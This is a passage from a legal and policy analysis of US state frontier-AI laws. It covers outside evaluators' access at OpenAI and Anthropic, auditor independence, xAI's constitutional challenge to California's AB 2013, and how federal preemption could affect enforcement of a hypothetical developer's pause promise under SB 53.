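| What the company can keep out of the published report | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, and employees' statements that Apollo can't confirm independently | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

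Transluce expects access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, but its agreement with OpenAI bars it from publishing any results about such models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. If Transluce found something like Saltmarsh's skipped test, the committee would learn of it, but the public might not.

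Conversations with employees are restricted too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it without prior approval. An employee who wanted to report a breach discreetly would therefore do better to contact the Attorney General.

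Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz seems right both to welcome OpenAI's decision to admit credible evaluators when nobody was forcing it to and to conclude that it had not kept Altman's promise.

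Evaluators can also lose their access. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a framework to describe how the company uses outside assessors. If Anthropic wrote in its compliance framework that METR "has ongoing access to our internal systems", ending that access would breach the framework unless Anthropic amended it first.

### Whether the state can use what it receives

Somebody in government still has to read these reports and recognize when something is wrong. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues say SB 53's approach is to empower public bodies to verify companies' claims, but conclude that California must strengthen its system for evaluating AI and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. They add that the state will have to choose how to triage incident information as it implements the law. Without triage, a report about a dangerous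 model could sit unread among dozens of minor ones.

California's Department of Justice expected to need eight people for its SB 53 work, and they would have to deal with every company the law covers, whereas METR has six people inside Anthropic alone. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential summaries, is best known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes.

One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined that office. Another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves are too few to show a trend, but they illustrate that California has to compete for experts against the companies it oversees.

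New York has a supervising office that can make rules, but it is only beginning to hire. Illinois reduces the need for technical expertise in government by having companies pay private auditors to do much of the technical work. If an audit clearly found that a company had skipped a test, the Illinois attorney general could act without repeating the audit. The attorney general's office would still need its own expertise to resolve a dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate.

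### The case for audits and the objections

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change in Illinois as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The case for independent verification is strongest for promises that leave records. An auditor can ask for Saltmarsh's contract with its outside testers, the date the test ended and the date researchers began using the model. The auditor can check these records without a theory of how dangerous AI is, and SB 53's reports might never reveal them.

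Audit fees are a weak objection for companies of this size. An audit that cost $5 million a year would take 1 percent of revenue from a company at the $500 million revenue threshold and 0.01 percent from one with $50 billion. Giving more people access to sensitive systems is a more serious concern, since a careless auditor could leak the secrets that the framework is supposed to protect. Qualified auditors are also scarce. The same few organizations keep appearing in these arrangements. METR, for example, is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

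Their independence is a harder problem. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic socially and too dependent on its permission to be a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest. METR has criticized Anthropic's reports, which is evidence against outright capture, but even an honest reviewer can give friends the benefit of the doubt.

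Illinois's audits avoid one of these weaknesses, because a company can't lawfully cancel them. But they may introduce a financial weakness, because the company hires the auditor and could choose a more agreeable one the following year. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, which protects its independence, but that arrangement would be hard to sustain for annual audits of every large developer. A state could instead assign auditors and charge companies a fee, but it would need more staff to run the system.

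The most serious objection is that an audit can't strengthen a weak promise. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays Nathan Calvin's charge that Anthropic's compliance framework contains "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, an auditor could examine Anthropic's internal use of a dangerous model and correctly find that the company had followed every applicable rule.

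Auditors could make vague commitments more embarrassing for a company by reporting that they couldn't tell whether it had complied with a particular sentence. But companies will know that an auditor will test each sentence, which gives them another reason to write commitments that are easy to meet. If Saltmarsh had promised only to "consider" outside testing, its auditor could have accepted the minutes of a ten-minute meeting as evidence of compliance, and Saltmarsh could have advertised a clean audit.

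## Constitutional and federal challenges to state AI laws

SB 53 can make a promise to pause enforceable only while the law remains in force. A court could strike down part of it, or Congress could preempt it. The lawsuit that comes closest to threatening it concerns a different California statute, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train their models. On December 29, 2025, xAI sued to block AB 2013. The suit does not challenge SB 53, and in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI requests an order against AB 2013 alone. The motion cites xAI's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework as a limited disclosure that the company made under AB 2013 as a precaution.

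The case matters for SB 53 because both laws require companies to publish information that they might prefer to keep private.

### xAI's three arguments

AB 2013 lists twelve topics for the summary, including where the data came from, how much there is, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and how the developer cleaned it. The law covers systems released since January 2022.

xAI's broadest argument is about free speech. The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent, even about plain facts, so a state needs a justification for forcing a company to publish something. How good the justification must be depends on the test a court applies:

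| Test | Speech it covers | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most compelled speech | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| The *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 case on lawyers' advertising | Factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | The requirement is justified and not unduly burdensome |

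xAI wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. It cites *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied that test to a law requiring social media companies to report on their content-moderation policies. xAI also claims that AB 2013 discriminates by viewpoint, because it exempts systems used only for security, aircraft or national defense. Sokhansanj finds this argument weak, since an exemption based on what a system does isn't obviously a judgment about anyone's opinions.

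xAI's second argument is that its trade secrets are private property, and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. xAI argues that the sources and size of its datasets are trade secrets, that publishing them would destroy their value, and that California offers no payment. It began developing models in 2023, before legislators introduced AB 2013, so it says it invested expecting this information to stay secret.

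xAI also calls the law too vague to follow. AB 2013 doesn't define "dataset", and xAI says it can't tell whether a "high-level summary" means 100 words or 100 pages.

### The ruling and the appeal

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law in an order dated March 4, 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he agreed that xAI could sue, because California had declined to rule out enforcing the law against it. But he found its trade-secret claim too abstract, because xAI had argued that differences between companies' datasets are valuable without alleging that its own were unique. OpenAI and Anthropic had also published dataset summaries without suing, which makes it harder to argue that compliance necessarily reveals secrets.

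On free speech, Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. He found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He also thought the list of topics made the law clear enough, at least at that early stage.

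xAI appealed. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18 and had published no decision by November 28. Bernal has paused his own proceedings, and developers must still publish their summaries. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, but the judges may have to choose among the three tests to decide it. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

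California told the court that the summaries are "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief with a coalition of 28 scholars and groups, compares the summaries to ingredient labels and argues for the *Zauderer* test. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization, also sided with the state, and its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for lenient review of laws that require accurate product information.

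The judges will start from the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), which upheld an Oregon law requiring drug companies to explain price increases, over a partial dissent that favored strict scrutiny. Bernal relied on that decision too. The drug industry has asked the Supreme Court to review it. On June 22, 2026, the justices asked the federal government for its views, according to *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions* (Scherer, 2026). The Court eventually hears roughly 70 to 75 percent of the cases in which it makes this request, according to a figure quoted in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (Morgan, 2026). xAI supported the drug companies in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), arguing that the Ninth Circuit's reasoning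 would let states demand almost any information about a product. A Supreme Court ruling in the drug case could therefore change the rules for SB 53.

### How far the arguments reach SB 53

A broad free-speech ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would probably threaten them less.

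The trade-secret argument is weak against SB 53 because the law lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish, while AB 2013 doesn't expressly allow this. The vagueness argument has more force against SB 53's requirement to describe how a company "approaches" ten topics. It would be less useful in a case about a broken promise, because the company would have written the disputed words itself.

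The free-speech argument is harder to assess. Bernal applied a more lenient test because AB 2013 informs customers. A framework also covers the security of unreleased models and their use inside the company, which have much less to do with any sale. It contains judgments about catastrophic risk too, and people disagree about those far more than about the size of a dataset. A developer could argue that describing its approach to catastrophe is closer to describing a policy on hate speech than to listing ingredients, so strict scrutiny should apply, as in *X Corp.*

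California has a stronger interest in SB 53 than in AB 2013, because preventing mass deaths matters more than helping people choose a chatbot. Developers' right to redact what they publish also makes SB 53 less burdensome. If xAI challenged SB 53, it would have to reconcile that challenge with its earlier arguments. It complained that AB 2013 doesn't require developers to warn the public of dangers, and it told the Supreme Court that health and safety warnings may qualify for the *Zauderer* test. SB 53 might survive even strict scrutiny, but that is far from certain.

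Some parts of SB 53 are more vulnerable to constitutional challenge than others. The rule that a company must justify material changes to its framework resembles Oregon's rule on drug price increases. Morgan, whose organization opposes such laws, objects that a drug company can never be sure it has listed every factor behind a price. A developer could make the same complaint about its reasons for dropping a safeguard. The requirement to send confidential reports to the state is probably safer, because the Ninth Circuit is more suspicious of laws that make companies speak directly to the public.

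A Ninth Circuit ruling would bind federal trial judges in California but not the state judges who would normally hear an SB 53 penalty case. A developer that expected to lose in state court would therefore have a reason to sue first in federal court.

### What would be left to comply with

SB 53's duty to publish compels speech, but its duty to comply with what a developer has published governs conduct. If Saltmarsh AI promises not to release a model before outside testing and then releases it without that testing, the Attorney General would object to the release. Free speech can limit an order to halt work, but it is a much weaker objection to the duty to comply.

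Saltmarsh could reply that the state was penalizing it for what it had written. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991). Two newspapers had promised a source confidentiality and then printed his name, and the Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent him from seeking damages. The newspapers had chosen to make their promise, and a pause condition is also voluntary, because SB 53 requires a framework but not a pause.

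The duty to comply only requires a developer to do what its own framework says. If a court struck down the duty to publish a framework, it would have to decide whether to sever that duty, meaning remove it and leave the rest of the law in force. California courts ask whether the remaining text makes sense, whether it can work by itself, and whether legislators would have enacted it without the invalid part. A clause declaring a law severable makes severance more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

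Without the reference to publishing, the text would still make sense, because it would require developers to write, implement and comply with a framework, even an unpublished one. These duties could also work in practice, since the Attorney General could subpoena the framework. What legislators would have wanted is less clear, because the act's title and stated purpose concern transparency. But they set a separate penalty for failing to comply with a framework, so a court would probably conclude that they would have kept the duty to comply.

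Even then, a pause promise would be much weaker. Saltmarsh could take its framework off its website. The rule requiring it to publish and justify changes would probably fall along with the duty to publish, so it could delete the pause promise in private. Outsiders might never learn that the promise had existed, or that Saltmarsh had dropped it the day before a release.

A broader ruling could free Saltmarsh from having to write a framework at all. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not require online companies to write reports on the risk of exposing children to harmful material, even though the companies had to show them only to the state. A court could apply the same reasoning to frameworks. California could answer that those reports pushed companies to restrict lawful speech, whereas a framework is mainly about weapons, cyberattacks and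 loss of control.

Developers might regret winning a free-speech challenge to disclosure requirements. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology calls disclosure the lightest form of regulation available. If states could no longer require it, they might regulate conduct directly, with rules such as the deployment ban that New York dropped, and free-speech objections to those rules would be weaker.

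### What the executive order can do

President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on December 11, 2025. It told the U.S. attorney general to create a task force to challenge laws that conflict with his policy of uniform, minimal regulation (JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*). The Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026, and refer them to the task force (Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026)).

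The order did not repeal or suspend SB 53. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override conflicting state law, a rule called preemption. A president can direct federal agencies but can't override a state statute just by announcing a policy. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not use a memorandum to make Texas courts reconsider a death-row prisoner's case, even though he was trying to carry out a treaty obligation. A federal agency's regulations can override state law, but only if Congress has given the agency authority over the subject.

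The order therefore works mainly through lawsuits. The Department of Justice memo that created the task force on January 9, 2026, lists unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce among the grounds for suing. That claim would be hard to make against SB 53. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on the treatment of pigs, even though the law mostly affected farmers in other states. Like that law, SB 53 applies the same rules to companies inside and outside California. The government would also struggle to argue that existing federal law displaces SB 53, because Congress has passed no law on frontier AI frameworks.

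The Justice Department has used the order against Colorado, whose AI law concerns discrimination by automated systems. xAI sued over that law on April 9, 2026 (Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026), and the department joined the case later that month. One of its arguments is that the law unconstitutionally exempts systems used to increase diversity (Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*). SB 53 has no such exemption, so that argument wouldn't apply to it.

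The Colorado case shows how a lawsuit can stop a state from enforcing a law before any court has found it invalid. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that the state agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request for an injunction. If California made a similar agreement over SB 53, a developer could break a pause promise with little immediate risk of a penalty.

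The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53. It could still affect the law by supporting a developer's lawsuit, or by using its brief in the Oregon case to argue for tighter limits on state disclosure rules.

### Removing state duties or replacing them

Congress could displace SB 53 outright, but it has rejected or abandoned such proposals. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in spring 2026 Jenner & Block described legislative efforts as unsuccessful. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then expire, so supporters of preemption have a few weeks before they must start again. A bill passed by the new Congress would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

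The president and the industry have their own preferences. In late September, executives of leading AI companies met Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favored self-regulation over government oversight, as WilmerHale recounts. If Congress wrote that approach into law and barred states from regulating frontier safety, companies' promises could become voluntary again. A federal law could instead replace the state rules with a national duty. The table applies these possibilities to a pause condition that Saltmarsh has already published:

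| | SB 53 today | Federal law that only removes state duties | National duty modeled on SB 53 | National duty with minimum safety standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must Saltmarsh keep its promise? | Yes, while it remains in the framework | Not under SB 53 | Yes, while it remains in the framework | Yes, and it might have to pause without a promise |
| Who can enforce the duty? | California's Attorney General | Nobody | Whoever Congress chooses | Whoever Congress chooses |
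| Can Saltmarsh delete the promise? | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless Congress limits changes | Yes, but the minimum standards still apply |

A national duty modeled on SB 53 could make a pause promise easier to enforce, because Saltmarsh couldn't argue that its Texas data centers were outside the law's reach. But if Congress let only a federal agency enforce the duty, a president who opposed strict AI regulation could appoint officials who would rarely do so. California might also be unable to seek an injunction under its Unfair Competition Law. Letting state attorneys general enforce the national duty would reduce both problems.

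A federal law that only removed state duties might still leave some promises enforceable. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), members of a frequent-flyer program sued after the airline changed its terms and devalued credits they had already earned. The Supreme Court held that federal law barred their claims under a state consumer-fraud statute but allowed them to sue for breach of contract, because a contract claim would enforce the airline's own promise. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Bonta might survive a federal law that displaced SB 53. Anthropic's published framework would be harder to enforce this way, since it isn't a contract with California.

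Deception claims might also survive. In *Altria Group v. Good* (2008), the Supreme Court allowed smokers to sue under Maine's deceptive-practices law over advertising for "light" cigarettes, even though a federal statute restricted what states could require in cigarette advertising. If Saltmarsh told customers that it had paused when it hadn't, California could make a similar argument. But Congress could write a broader ban that covered these claims.

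The wording of a federal law would also affect whether California could penalize Saltmarsh for promises it had already broken. If Congress ended state framework duties from a future date, California might still collect a penalty for an earlier breach. If Congress barred states from enforcing those duties at all, Saltmarsh could ask the judge to dismiss a case already underway.
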